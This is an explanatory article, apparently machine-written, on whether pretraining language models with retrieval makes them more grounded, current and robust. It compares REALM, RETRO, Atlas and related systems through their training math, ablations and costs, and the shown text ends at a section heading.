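# Does pretraining with retrieval make language models more grounded, more current and more robust out of domain?

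## What is retrieval-augmented pretraining, and what is claimed for it?

Retrieval-augmented pretraining gives a language model passages from a searchable collection of documents while it learns to predict text. An ordinary language model learns from running text alone and then answers from what it retained. Researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta built the best-known versions between 2020 and 2022. They hoped the models would base their answers on sources, stay current when someone updates the documents, and handle unfamiliar material better. New versions appeared in 2026, but Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) note in *Search From the Start* that developers still usually add search only after pretraining.

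### Prediction, weights and documents

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the probability of a text of n tokens is a product of one prediction per token, each made from the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that follows and slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable. GPT models learn this way. Google's BERT uses masked-word prediction, which hides words inside a passage and has the model fill them in from the text on both sides. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The ___ is the currency of the United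 Kingdom", where the missing word is "pound".

As with "pound", a model needs more than grammar to complete "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is ___". The training data contains many pages that pair the office with a name, and training on each one raises the probability of that name in similar sentences. A fact is stored in the weights only in this sense. No entry in the model lists the prime minister, and the weights that produce the name also contribute to many unrelated predictions. Facts that a model can produce this way are its parametric knowledge ("parameters" is another word for weights), and a model trained and used without retrieval is a parametric model.

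Guu and colleagues saw two problems with storing facts in a network's weights. It is hard to tell which facts the network holds or where, and holding more of them takes a bigger network. They illustrate the second problem with scores for T5, a Google model that answered questions from its weights alone. On a set of real Google queries, T5 answered 27.0% correctly with 223 million parameters and 34.5% with 11 billion, a gain of 7.5 points for a model about fifty times the size.

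Facts also go out of date. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister on 20 July 2026 (official transcript, *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister*, 2026; Scripps News, *Andy Burnham officially takes over as Britain's prime minister*, 2026). A parametric model whose training text ends in spring 2026 will still rank Starmer as the more likely answer until someone retrains it.

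Retrieval adds a datastore, which is a collection of documents, and a retriever, which selects the few documents most relevant to the current text. To search quickly, the retriever uses an index, which often represents the content of each passage as a vector (a list of numbers), with related passages close together. The model then predicts each token from the preceding text and the retrieved passages. Given a news report from August 2026, a model can answer "Burnham" even if its weights alone would make "Starmer" the likelier answer. It won't necessarily do so, because the document contradicts its parametric knowledge, a situation known as a knowledge conflict.

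### Where retrieval can enter

A developer can connect the retriever at several stages of a model's development, the earliest of which is pretraining. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) trained their model RETRO from scratch with access to retrieved passages. They also tried retrofitting, which means adding retrieval components to a finished parametric model and training it further. They froze the old weights and trained only the new ones, on 3% as many sequences as pretraining had used.

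Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training, after pretraining, on a particular task. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) joined a retriever to BART, a model pretrained without one, and fine-tuned the pair on tasks such as question answering. Their name for the method, RAG, is now the general term for giving a model retrieved text.

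Retrieval can be added only at inference, with no further training of the language model. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced kNN-LM, which takes a trained model and stores every context in a text collection together with the token that followed it. At each prediction, the system looks up the most similar stored contexts, turns the tokens that followed them into a second set of probabilities, and mixes these with the model's own in a fixed proportion. A simpler method puts the retrieved passages before the question in the model's input.

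The table classifies five systems that recur in this literature, largely following *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023). The fifth, Atlas, comes from *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022).

| System | Year | Where retrieval enters | Starting point | Datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 2020 | Pretraining and fine-tuning | BERT, already pretrained | Wikipedia, 13 million passages |
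| RETRO | 2021 | Pretraining; also tested by retrofitting | Untrained weights, or a finished parametric model | Up to 1.75 trillion tokens of web pages, books, news and code |
| Atlas | 2022 | Pretraining and fine-tuning | T5, already pretrained | Wikipedia (37 million passages), alone or with other text |
| RAG | 2020 | Fine-tuning | BART, already pretrained | Wikipedia, 21 million passages |
| kNN-LM | 2019 | Inference only | A finished parametric model | One entry per token, up to about 3 billion |

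The categories in the table are not fully distinct. REALM and Atlas belong under pretraining because they learned from general text with documents available, but both started from models that had already learned facts without retrieval. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a model that has had documents from its first training step. RETRO is the main early example of such a model, and two systems from 2026 are newer examples. Ponkshe and colleagues insert search queries and their results into ordinary training text, so that their model, QueryLM, learns to search as it learns to write. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) marks the factual phrases in the training text and leaves them out of the prediction objective, so that the model learns to fetch them from a store.

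The subtitle of *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can also mislead readers. It refers to the interaction between pretraining and retrieval, but the researchers pretrained all their models without retrieved documents and supplied passages only at test time.

### How researchers keep score

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next:

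perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Khandelwal and colleagues measured a perplexity of 34.84 on a collection of books for a model trained on Wikipedia, and 11.89 for one trained on books. However, perplexity counts every token, and most tokens are not facts. A retriever that finds a near-copy of the test passage will lower perplexity a great deal without improving the model's knowledge of facts such as who governs Britain.

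Exact match is the share of answers identical to one on a list of accepted answers, so "Burnham" is marked wrong if the list has only "Andy Burnham". Ponkshe and colleagues score more loosely, by checking whether the output contains the right answer or having another language model judge it, so their percentages are not comparable with exact-match scores from 2020.

A closed-book test gives the model no documents. Parametric models normally work this way. A model pretrained with retrieval takes the test with its retriever switched off, which gives an idea of how much knowledge its weights hold on their own.

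### Three claims, three tests

The first claim is that retrieval makes answers grounded, meaning that they depend on the retrieved text and that the text supports them. Lewis and colleagues argued in 2020 that RAG's grounding in Wikipedia made it "hallucinate" (invent statements) less. Accuracy alone can't show that an answer is grounded, because a model can be right for another reason. RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues count that as a strength, and it is one for a user who wants correct answers, but those answers did not come directly from a retrieved passage.

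A better test changes the document and watches the answer. Take the report that names Burnham, put another name in its place, and ask again. If the model still answers "Burnham", the document was not deciding the matter. Ponkshe and colleagues run this test with altered facts, such as a passage that moves Albert Einstein's birth from 1879 to 1889, and compute

log P(original value) − log P(altered value)

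The result is positive if the model favours the original value and negative if it favours the altered one. A model that follows its documents should move towards whichever value the passage supports. It will also repeat any mistakes in those documents, so a high score does not guarantee that its answers are true.

The second claim is that updating a model's documents can keep it current. Borgeaud and colleagues suggested that updating the database might be enough, and would cost orders of magnitude less than retraining. An index swap tests this by replacing the datastore, leaving the weights unchanged and asking the same questions again. The model should answer Starmer with a datastore from June 2026 and Burnham with one from August, while its answers to questions whose facts have not changed should stay the same.

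Guu and colleagues tried this on REALM, replacing a Wikipedia snapshot from 2018 with one from 2020. The model completed "Jennifer ___ formed the production company Excellent Cadaver" correctly with "Lawrence" only when it used the newer snapshot. Asked to fill in the prime minister of the United Kingdom, it produced "Thatcher" with both snapshots, three decades after Margaret Thatcher had left office. Guu and colleagues suspected that this was because her name occurs very often in Wikipedia. Two examples are too few to estimate how often a swap works, but they show that it can work for one fact and fail for another in the same model.

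Lewis and colleagues made the test more systematic by using 82 offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. RAG named about 70% of the leaders correctly when the index matched the year and at most 12% when it did not, which shows that the right names were coming from the index. But RAG's language model was pretrained without retrieval, so this well-known result is evidence that a model can be updated by swapping its index, not that pretraining with retrieval helps.

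The third claim is robustness out of domain, meaning on kinds of text or questions that were rare or absent in training. Nearly every model does worse on such material, so tests of this claim should measure the advantage over a parametric model on familiar text and whether it persists on unfamiliar text.

Performance in a new domain also depends on whether the datastore covers it. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave their Wikipedia-trained model a datastore of books, its perplexity on books fell from 34.84 to 20.47, a large improvement but still well short of the model trained on books. The model hadn't trained on books, but the datastore contained plenty of similar text. Borgeaud and colleagues set a harder test, using Wikipedia articles that editors had added or heavily revised in September 2021, months after the training text and datastore were collected. RETRO kept an advantage at every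 model size they tried, but it had trained on Wikipedia, and new facts in a familiar style are a milder test than, say, medical records.

### Compared with what?

Any of these tests can overstate the benefit of retrieval if the comparison model is badly chosen. Guu and colleagues' results on the Google queries show how much the choice matters. REALM, with 330 million parameters, reached an exact match of 40.4%, which is 13.4 points above the T5 model nearest to it in size and 5.9 points above the T5 model with 11 billion parameters. Both comparisons support the claim that having documents helps, but they don't isolate the effect of having them during pretraining, because T5 had none when it answered.

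To isolate the effect of pretraining with retrieval, REALM should be compared with a model that gets retrieval only after pretraining. ORQA, an earlier system of the same size, had a retriever and the same fine-tuning, but its language model was pretrained without retrieved documents. It scored 33.3%, about 7 points below REALM. That gap comes from REALM's pretraining and is roughly half of its lead over the small T5.

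On the same kind of question, RETRO scored 45.5% after fine-tuning, against 30.4% for a closed-book parametric model of about the same size. RAG had reached 44.5% with a far smaller language model and no retrieval in pretraining. The systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of retrieval in pretraining, but much of RETRO's 15-point lead over the closed-book model probably comes from having access to the relevant passages.

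Matching two models by size is also difficult, because the components that read retrieved text add parameters, 30% for the smallest RETRO model and 8% for the largest. Wang and colleagues gave RETRO and GPT models the same decoder design, training text and number of training steps, and used that same text as the datastore so that neither had extra information. At 1.5 billion parameters, RETRO's perplexity was 8.10 and GPT's was 10.18. A RETRO model with 410 million parameters reached 10.06, about the same as the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT. The same number of training steps takes more computation for RETRO, though, because it also has to process the retrieved passages.

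Ponkshe and colleagues match computation instead. In their Wikipedia experiment, search queries and results make up slightly more than half of QueryLM's input, and the parametric model uses the equivalent computation on ordinary text. Both models then go through the same fine-tuning with search, which makes this one of the fairest available tests of whether early retrieval is worth the computation it uses. In the same study, a 400-million-parameter QueryLM beat SmolLM3-3B, an open model trained with about 6,700 times as much computation, but only QueryLM could search in that comparison.

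## How are a language model and a retriever trained together?

Ordinary text has no labels showing which document would help predict the next word. People can label the evidence for a few thousand questions, but not for the billions of words used in pretraining. REALM and Atlas therefore use the language model's predictions to train the retriever. When a document makes the correct word more probable, training raises that document's score. RETRO leaves its retriever unchanged and trains only the language model to use the retrieved text. Whether the retriever is trained largely determines how big the datastore can be and how much compute training takes.

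### REALM: retrieve, then predict

REALM splits each prediction into two steps. Let x be a sentence with a word missing, y the missing word and z a document. The retriever gives each document a probability, p(z|x). A second network, the reader, takes the sentence together with one document and gives the missing word a probability, p(y|z,x). The overall probability of the word is an average of the reader's probabilities, weighted by the retriever's:

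p(y|x) = Σ p(y|z,x) × p(z|x)

The sum runs over every document in the datastore.

The retriever consists of two encoders, both of them transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and GPT. One turns the sentence into a vector, and the other turns a document's title and body into a vector of the same length. The relevance score f(x,z) is the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them position by position and adding up the results. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

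p(z|x) = exp f(x,z) / Σ exp f(x,z′)

A document's vector does not depend on the sentence, so the system can compute it once and store it. The reader, however, processes the sentence and the document as a single sequence, in which any token can affect the representation of any other, so it has to run again for each new pair.

REALM had 13 million passages, too many to run through the reader for every training sentence. Guu and colleagues therefore used only the passages with the highest scores (eight in pretraining, five when answering questions) and assumed that nearly all the others had a probability close to zero. The scores are inner products, and approximate search algorithms can find the largest ones without comparing the sentence with every stored vector.

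An example in the REALM paper shows the two steps. The word "Fermat" is missing from a sentence about constructing an equilateral triangle, which ends "because 3 is a ___ prime". BERT, without retrieval, gave the correct word a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁴. When REALM's reader had a passage about 257-sided polygons, which mentions that 257 is a Fermat prime, the probability rounded to 1. Averaged over all eight retrieved documents, it was 0.129, so the retriever cannot have given that passage a probability of more than about 13%. The remaining error came from the retriever, since the reader had made full use of the passage.

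### How the retriever learns from a prediction

Training adjusts both networks to raise log p(y|x), where y is the word that really stood in the text. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises this quantity fastest. For the retriever, Guu and colleagues derive it as follows. Only p(z|x) depends on the retriever's weights, so

∇ log p(y|x) = (1 / p(y|x)) × Σ p(y|z,x) ∇p(z|x)

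The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so p(z|x) ∇ log p(z|x) can replace ∇p(z|x). Bayes' rule then simplifies the factors in front: p(y|z,x) × p(z|x) / p(y|x) equals p(z|y,x), the probability of the document once the answer is known. This gives

∇ log p(y|x) = Σ p(z|y,x) ∇ log p(z|x)

From the softmax formula, ∇ log p(z|x) is ∇f(x,z) minus the average of ∇f over all documents, weighted by p(z|x). Substituting this and collecting terms gives

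∇ log p(y|x) = Σ [p(z|y,x) − p(z|x)] ∇f(x,z)

The bracket is the weight r(z) with which a training step pushes the score of document z. Written out with Bayes' rule, it is

r(z) = [p(y|z,x) / p(y|x) − 1] × p(z|x)

The weight is positive if the reader does better with this document than it does on average, and negative if it does worse.

Suppose the training sentence is "___ became prime minister of the United Kingdom in July 2026", the missing word is "Burnham", and the retriever returns three documents:

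| Document | Retriever's probability | Reader's probability of "Burnham" | Product | Probability given the answer | Weight r(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of the office | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Report of the handover | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| Biography of Keir Starmer | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.17 |

The products add up to p(y|x) = 0.30. For the report, r(z) is (0.8 / 0.30 − 1) × 0.3 = +0.50. The training step changes the encoders to raise the inner product between the sentence and the report, so the retriever will rank the report higher for similar sentences in future. The two negative weights lower the scores of the other documents. The score for the history of the office falls more, even though the biography is less helpful, because the retriever had given the history more probability. The weights always sum to zero, so a document's score rises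 if the document is more helpful than average, even when all three are poor.

In the extreme case, the reader gives the right word a probability of 1 when given one document and 0 when given any other. Guu and colleagues show that the gradient is then identical to that of supervised training with that one document labelled as correct, so predicting missing words can replace human labels.

Documents outside the top k get no training signal on that step, however useful they would have been, which is one reason the gradient is only approximate. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to improve on this in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*. They add a second retriever, used only during training, that receives the answer as well as the question and approximates p(z|y,x) directly. The algorithm draws passages from this retriever,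 accepts or rejects each one according to how well it explains the answer, and uses the accepted ones as labels. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries also used to test REALM and T5, exact match rose from 50.5% with top-k training to 51.1%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it rose from 72.8% to 75.2%. These modest gains come from fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a language model that had already been pretrained, so they do not show what the method would do in pretraining.

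A more basic limitation is that REALM's training objective favours documents that agree with the training text. If a training sentence from 2025 names Starmer as prime minister, a document that names Burnham will usually get a negative weight, even if it is accurate. The objective has no term that rewards the model for following a document that disagrees with the training text.

### Guiding the retriever early in training

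The formula for r(z) also shows how training can fail at the start. A retriever with random weights returns unrelated documents, so the reader learns to ignore them. The reader's probability for the missing word is then about the same whichever document it gets, so the ratio p(y|z,x) / p(y|x) is close to 1 and every r(z) is close to zero. As a result, the retriever stops learning and keeps returning unrelated documents. To avoid this cold-start problem, Guu and colleagues first trained the retriever on a simpler task, the inverse cloze task, in which it has to find the document a given sentence came from, and they started the reader from BERT's weights.

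REALM also changes which words the model has to predict. The model can fill in a missing "of" from grammar alone, so predicting that word doesn't help train the retriever. REALM therefore hides one name or date in each training example, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969". A separate model finds the names, and a text pattern finds the dates.

Even a name can be easy to guess from its sentence. For such cases Guu and colleagues added an empty "null document" to the retrieved ones. When no document is needed, the retriever can assign its probability to the empty document instead of to an arbitrary passage. The null document also makes it possible to measure how much a real document helps. Guu and colleagues call this measure retrieval utility:

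RU(z|x) = log p(y|z,x) − log p(y|∅,x)

where ∅ is the null document. If the reader in the example above gave "Burnham" a probability of 0.1 with the empty document, the report of the handover would have a utility of log(0.8 / 0.1), or about 2.1, and the biography of Starmer log(0.05 / 0.1), or about −0.7. A negative value can mean that the document is irrelevant. It can also mean that the sentence needed no outside knowledge, or that the reader's weights already held the fact.

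Retrieval utility rose steadily during REALM's pretraining and predicted the later question-answering score better than the log-likelihood of the missing words did. Perplexity is calculated from the same log-likelihood, so it can improve even if the model isn't making better use of its documents.

A last precaution is needed when the training text is also in the datastore. The most helpful document for a masked sentence is then the page it came from, which contains the missing word. That page would get a large positive weight, and the retriever would learn to look for identical strings instead of related content. REALM excludes the page from the candidates. RETRO discards passages from the document it is training on, and Atlas discards the training passage itself, although copies elsewhere in the datastore can still be retrieved.

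### Keeping the index up to date

Every training step changes the document encoder, but the vectors in the index come from an earlier version of it, so the index ranks documents as an older retriever would. Guu and colleagues dealt with this by running two jobs in parallel. One trained the model on 64 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The other used 16 TPUs to re-encode all 13 million passages with a copy of the current weights, and returned a new index about once every 500 training steps. Between rebuilds, the training job used the outdated index only to pick candidate passages, then rescored them with the current weights before computing the gradient. Over 200,000 steps, this required about 400 rebuilds and more than five billion passage encodings.

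Guu and colleagues removed or changed parts of the design one at a time to find out which mattered. They measured exact match on the Natural Questions development set and, before any fine-tuning, how often one of the top five passages contained the answer.

| Version | Exact match (%) | Answer in top five passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| Hides random spans of text | 35.3 | 26.1 |
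| Hides random tokens | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Rebuilds the index 30 times less often | 28.7 | 15.1 |
| REALM's retriever, original reader | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| Original retriever, REALM's reader | 35.3 | 13.9 |
| Neither network pretrained with retrieval (ORQA) | 31.3 | 13.9 |

The bottom row is the baseline for all the others. Pretraining with retrieval improved on ORQA by only one point when random tokens were hidden. With a stale index, the model scored 2.6 points below the version that skipped pretraining with retrieval. REALM's advantage therefore depended on how the pretraining was done. The two mixed versions show that the training improved both the retriever and the reader, but it improved the retriever more. REALM's retriever with the original reader scored within a point of the full system.

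REALM scored 40.4% on the test set when it trained on news and retrieved from Wikipedia, and 39.2% when it used Wikipedia for both. A T5 model about 30 times its size scored 34.5%. In these tests, REALM could only answer by selecting a run of words from a retrieved passage, while T5 wrote its answers freely.

Later work found that the published score understated what REALM could do. In *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM*, Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues (2021) obtained 39.4% when they repeated the original fine-tuning, which ran on a single machine and processed one question at a time. Training with batches of 16 questions, exact instead of approximate search and ten passages per question raised the score to 42.8%. Adding human labels for the evidence passages and giving the reader 100 passages at test time raised it to 44.8%. The model's design and pretraining stayed the same,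 yet the total gain of 5.4 points is not much smaller than the 7 points that separate REALM from ORQA. The comparison with ORQA is still valid because both systems had the same fine-tuning, but comparisons between REALM and later systems are much weaker evidence about pretraining.

Balachandran and colleagues also found that both networks still made many errors. On the development set, the retriever's top five passages contained the answer for about 64% of the questions, but the system answered only 36% correctly. For the difference, about 28% of the questions, the passages contained the answer but the reader selected the wrong words.

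### RETRO: a frozen retriever and a much larger datastore

Borgeaud and colleagues wanted a model that could retrieve from a datastore far larger than Wikipedia while writing any kind of text. REALM retrieves once per sentence or question, but their model, RETRO, divides a sequence of 2,048 tokens into 32 chunks of 64 and retrieves separately for each chunk.

RETRO's retriever is a pretrained BERT model whose weights never change. It averages BERT's output over each chunk's tokens to get a vector, then finds the stored chunks with the closest vectors, called neighbours. Each neighbour consists of the matching 64-token chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document. In training, RETRO receives two neighbours per chunk.

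The neighbours of one chunk help to predict the next. If RETRO searched with the very chunk it was predicting, the results would give away words that the model had not yet produced. The first chunk therefore has no retrieved text, and every later token depends on the tokens before it and on the neighbours of earlier chunks:

log p(text) = Σ log p(token | earlier tokens, neighbours of earlier chunks)

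The retrieved text enters the model through attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. A small encoder with two layers first turns the neighbours into vectors, one for each retrieved token. It also takes in the model's representation of the current chunk, so that it can encode the same neighbour differently in different contexts. Chunked cross-attention then connects these vectors to the main model. For a token with representation h and a set of retrieved vectors Y, it computes

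CA(h, Y) = softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

where K, Q and V are matrices that the model learns. The softmax term compares h with each retrieved token and produces weights that sum to one. The rest of the formula takes a weighted average of the retrieved tokens' content, which the model adds to h. Each token attends only to the neighbours of the preceding chunk, so the cost grows in proportion to the amount of retrieved text. Information from earlier neighbours still reaches the token through the model's ordinary attention to its own previous text. RETRO performs chunked cross-attention in every third layer, starting partway up the network.

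An article about the novel *Great Circle*, written after RETRO's data was collected, shows how retrieved passages can help even when they contain no facts about the subject. The retriever found passages about the critical reception of other recent novels, which mentioned reviews in *Publishers Weekly*. Where the article mentioned the magazine's review of *Great Circle*, RETRO predicted the magazine's name much better than it did without retrieval. The passages helped because articles about novels tend to continue in similar ways.

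Borgeaud and colleagues found the same tendency when they removed parts of the neighbours. They measured bits per byte, which is related to perplexity and is also better when lower, on a collection of web pages. A small RETRO scored 0.987 without retrieval and 0.822 with it. Using only the matching chunks gave 22% of that improvement, while using only the text that followed them gave 56%.

Freezing the retriever makes a very large datastore practical. The vectors never become outdated, so RETRO needs to encode each chunk only once. Each training chunk's neighbours also stay the same, so Borgeaud and colleagues could find them all before training and store them with the training data. Searching during training would have been too slow. Their training datastore held 600 billion tokens, or about nine billion chunks, which is about 700 times as many entries as REALM's. For evaluation they expanded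 it to 1.75 trillion tokens, and searching it took about 10 milliseconds.

At this scale, storing chunks instead of single tokens also saves a lot of space. kNN-LM, which keeps a vector for every token, would need 15 terabytes for the four billion tokens of Wikipedia. RETRO needs 215 gigabytes for the same text and 93 terabytes for its full datastore.

RETRO needed a large datastore to get its results on web pages. With four billion tokens in the datastore, the largest model scored 0.78 bits per byte, the same as a parametric model to two decimal places. It scored 0.74 with 360 billion tokens and 0.66 with the full datastore, although text that overlaps with the test pages accounts for part of this gain.

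However, a frozen retriever cannot learn which passages help the language model. Similarity between two chunks in BERT's vectors is only a rough guide to whether one helps to continue the other, and it is a worse guide for questions, whose answers often look nothing like them. For Natural Questions, Borgeaud and colleagues gave RETRO 20 passages per question from DPR, a retriever that other researchers had trained to match questions with passages that answer them. RETRO's score of 45.5% therefore doesn't measure how well its own frozen retriever works. Fusion-in-Decoder, a fine-tuned system that used passages from the same retriever, scored 51.4%. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that RETRO relied too little on the retrieved text and suggested looking for ways to make it rely on that text more.

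Freezing the retriever also keeps it constant in experiments that vary other things. Singh and colleagues froze theirs for this reason in 2026, although they used it only at test time.

### Atlas: four ways to train the retriever

Izacard and colleagues returned to training both parts, but from a better starting point. They started with Contriever, a retriever the size of BERT that had already learned to match related texts without human labels, and a version of the language model T5 trained only on unlabelled text. Each model already worked on its own before joint pretraining, which took only 10,000 steps, compared with REALM's 200,000.

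Atlas reads 20 passages at a time with the method from Fusion-in-Decoder. Its language model, T5, has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Atlas attaches the query to each passage and encodes each pair separately. It then joins the 20 results into one long sequence, and the decoder attends to all of them as it writes. The computation for a transformer's attention grows with the square of the input's length, so encoding 20 passages separately takes about a twentieth of the attention computation of encoding them as one text. The decoder can still combine facts from different passages. REALM's reader can't, because it makes a separate prediction from each document and averages the results.

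Since the decoder sees all the passages together, it is less obvious which of them deserves credit for a good prediction. Izacard and colleagues compared four ways of deciding:

- Attention distillation (ADist) credits a passage according to how strongly the decoder attends to it while writing the output.
- EMDR², a method from earlier work, maximises the same sum as REALM's objective over the retrieved passages, but uses it to adjust only the retriever.
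- Perplexity distillation (PDist) gives the language model one passage at a time and credits each passage according to how probable it makes the correct output.
- Leave-one-out distillation (LOOP) removes one passage at a time from the full set and credits each passage according to how much worse the prediction becomes without it.

Except in EMDR², the credits become target probabilities. Training moves the retriever's probabilities towards these targets by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In the example of the three documents about the prime minister, the reader's probabilities for "Burnham" were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.05. PDist scales them to sum to one, which gives targets of 0.11, 0.84 and 0.05. REALM's gradient pushes towards 0.17, 0.80 and 0.03, because p(z|y,x) also depends on the probability the retriever already gave each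 document. PDist leaves that probability out, so a document's current rank within the retrieved set does not affect its target.

Izacard and colleagues compared the methods by using each one to pretrain a version of Atlas with three billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each version on 64 or 1,024 examples of three tasks: Natural Questions, fact-checking and dialogue. The table gives the average scores.

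| Retriever during pretraining | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| ADist | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| EMDR² | 43.3 | 49.6 |
| PDist | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| LOOP | 43.7 | 50.8 |

With 64 examples, every trained retriever beat the fixed one by 0.8 to 3.5 points, but with 1,024 examples the advantage disappeared. Izacard and colleagues found that none of the four methods was consistently best, and chose PDist because it was stable and required little computation. Training the language model made a much larger difference. With 64 examples, the average was 30.0 without any joint pretraining, and pretraining the language model with passages from a fixed retriever raised it by 12 points. They concluded that pretraining mainly taught the language model to use and combine information from the passages.

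In REALM's ablations, by contrast, the retriever contributed more than the reader. The different starting points probably explain much of this. Before REALM's pretraining, the top five passages contained the answer for only 13.9% of questions, so the retriever had a lot to learn. Atlas started with Contriever, which was already a capable retriever, and T5, which had never had to work with 20 passages at once. The Atlas result suggests that freezing the retriever during pretraining, as RETRO does, may do little harm if the retriever is good to begin with.

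In a separate comparison, freezing the retriever during fine-tuning lowered Atlas's average score from 44.1 to 41.1 with 64 examples and from 51.7 to 48.3 with 1,024. Izacard and colleagues avoided most of this loss by training only the query encoder. The document encoder stayed fixed, so the stored vectors remained valid and the index did not need rebuilding. This approach scored 45.7 with 64 examples, above the 44.1 from training both encoders, and 51.0 with 1,024. REALM had also trained only its query encoder during fine-tuning.

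The largest Atlas model, with 11 billion parameters, answered 42.4% of Natural Questions correctly after fine-tuning on 64 examples. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 39.6% with 64 examples in its prompt. With the full training set, Atlas reached 60.4%. Atlas's scores also depend on its strong language model, its strong retriever and its use of 20 passages per question, so they do not show how much joint pretraining contributed.

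### What each design costs

The three designs spend their computation in different places.

| | REALM | RETRO | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datastore in pretraining | 13 million passages | 600 billion tokens, about 9 billion chunks | 37 million Wikipedia passages, plus about 350 million from the web in the final models |
| Index rebuilding in pretraining | About every 500 steps | None | Every 1,000 steps in the comparisons, every 2,500 in the final models |
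| Retrieved text in pretraining | 8 documents per example, including the null document | 2 neighbours of 128 tokens per 64-token chunk | 20 passages per example |
| Length of pretraining with retrieval | 200,000 steps of 512 examples | 419 billion tokens | 10,000 steps of 64 examples in the comparisons, 128 in the final models |

RETRO takes in four retrieved tokens for each token of its own text, but only its small two-layer encoder processes them in full. Atlas puts every passage through the whole T5 encoder. But Atlas started from models that others had already trained, and its joint pretraining took orders of magnitude less computation than T5's original pretraining. The main version of RETRO was trained from scratch.

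Izacard and colleagues give a formula for the extra computation that index rebuilding requires, as a fraction of the cost of training:

overhead = (N × P_retriever) / (4 × B × K × P_model × R)

Here N is the number of documents in the index, B the number of examples per step, K the number of passages per example and R the number of steps between rebuilds. The two P terms are the parameter counts of the retriever and the language model. The factor of 4 is there because a training step takes about four times as much compute as running the model. With 37 million documents, 64 examples, 20 passages, 1,000 steps and a language model 25 times the size of the retriever, the overhead is about 30%. The relative overhead shrinks with a larger language model and grows with a larger datastore. With RETRO's nine billion chunks and Atlas's other settings, the formula gives an overhead of roughly 70 times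 the compute used for training itself.

Atlas can also keep its rankings current with less computation than a full index rebuild. It retrieves ten times as many passages as it needs from the stale index, re-encodes only those with the current retriever and keeps the best. This adds about 10% to the computation. It works only while the longer list still contains the right passages, so training for the final models combined this method with occasional full rebuilds.

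Atlas also needs a lot of memory, because fast search requires keeping its vectors in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs). The Wikipedia index takes up 49 gigabytes and the combined index 587. Izacard and colleagues compressed these to 4 and 50 gigabytes with little loss of accuracy, so the combined index can fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

In 2025, Cao and colleagues faced the same trade-off between a fresh index and a large one. They first rebuilt their index every 100 steps on a datastore of 68,000 passages for answering questions in conversation. The share of questions for which the retriever ranked the right passage first rose from 40% to 49%, and each rebuild took less than two minutes. For 24 million Wikipedia passages, a rebuild took six hours on four A100 GPUs, so rebuilding every 100 steps would have added 1,200 hours to a run of 20,000 steps. They rebuilt every 2,000 to 5,000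 steps instead, and the benefit was marginal. Their system paused training during each rebuild. REALM rebuilt its index while training continued, which hides the delay but doesn't reduce the computation.

*CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) avoids rebuilding the search index. The system first learns to compress each document into a few vectors, which it uses for search and gives to the language model in place of the text. It then freezes the compressor and trains only the query encoder and the language model, much as Atlas did when it fine-tuned the query encoder alone. Choosing the top k documents is an all-or-nothing step that would normally block the gradient. CLaRa uses only the chosen documents to compute an answer, but calculates the gradient as if it had used a softmax over all the candidates, so an error in the answer can still change how the system encodes the query. Like Cao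 and colleagues, He and colleagues started from language models that were already trained, including Mistral-7B, and trained the search on question-answering data.

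## Does the model store fewer facts in its weights?

Pretraining with retrieval can make a model store fewer facts in its weights, but the effect seems to depend on how reliably the retrieved text supplies the words it has to predict. In a 2024 experiment with near-perfect retrieval, small models lost a large part of their factual recall. RETRO, whose retrieved documents were much less helpful, still predicted text almost as well as a parametric model with retrieval turned off. A model that stores few facts should conflict less often with an updated document, but it also has less knowledge to use when the retriever finds nothing useful.

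The effect follows from how prediction errors drive training. If the model gives the correct token probability p, the training signal that raises that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the next word is "Burnham" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1 from the preceding text alone. The signal is 0.9, and repeated training on such sentences stores the name in the weights. If a retrieved news report raises the probability to 0.95, the signal falls to 0.05, and part of it adjusts the weights used to read the report. But when the retriever returns an unrelated document, the probability stays near 0.1 and the model learns the name as usual.

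### A test with perfect retrieval

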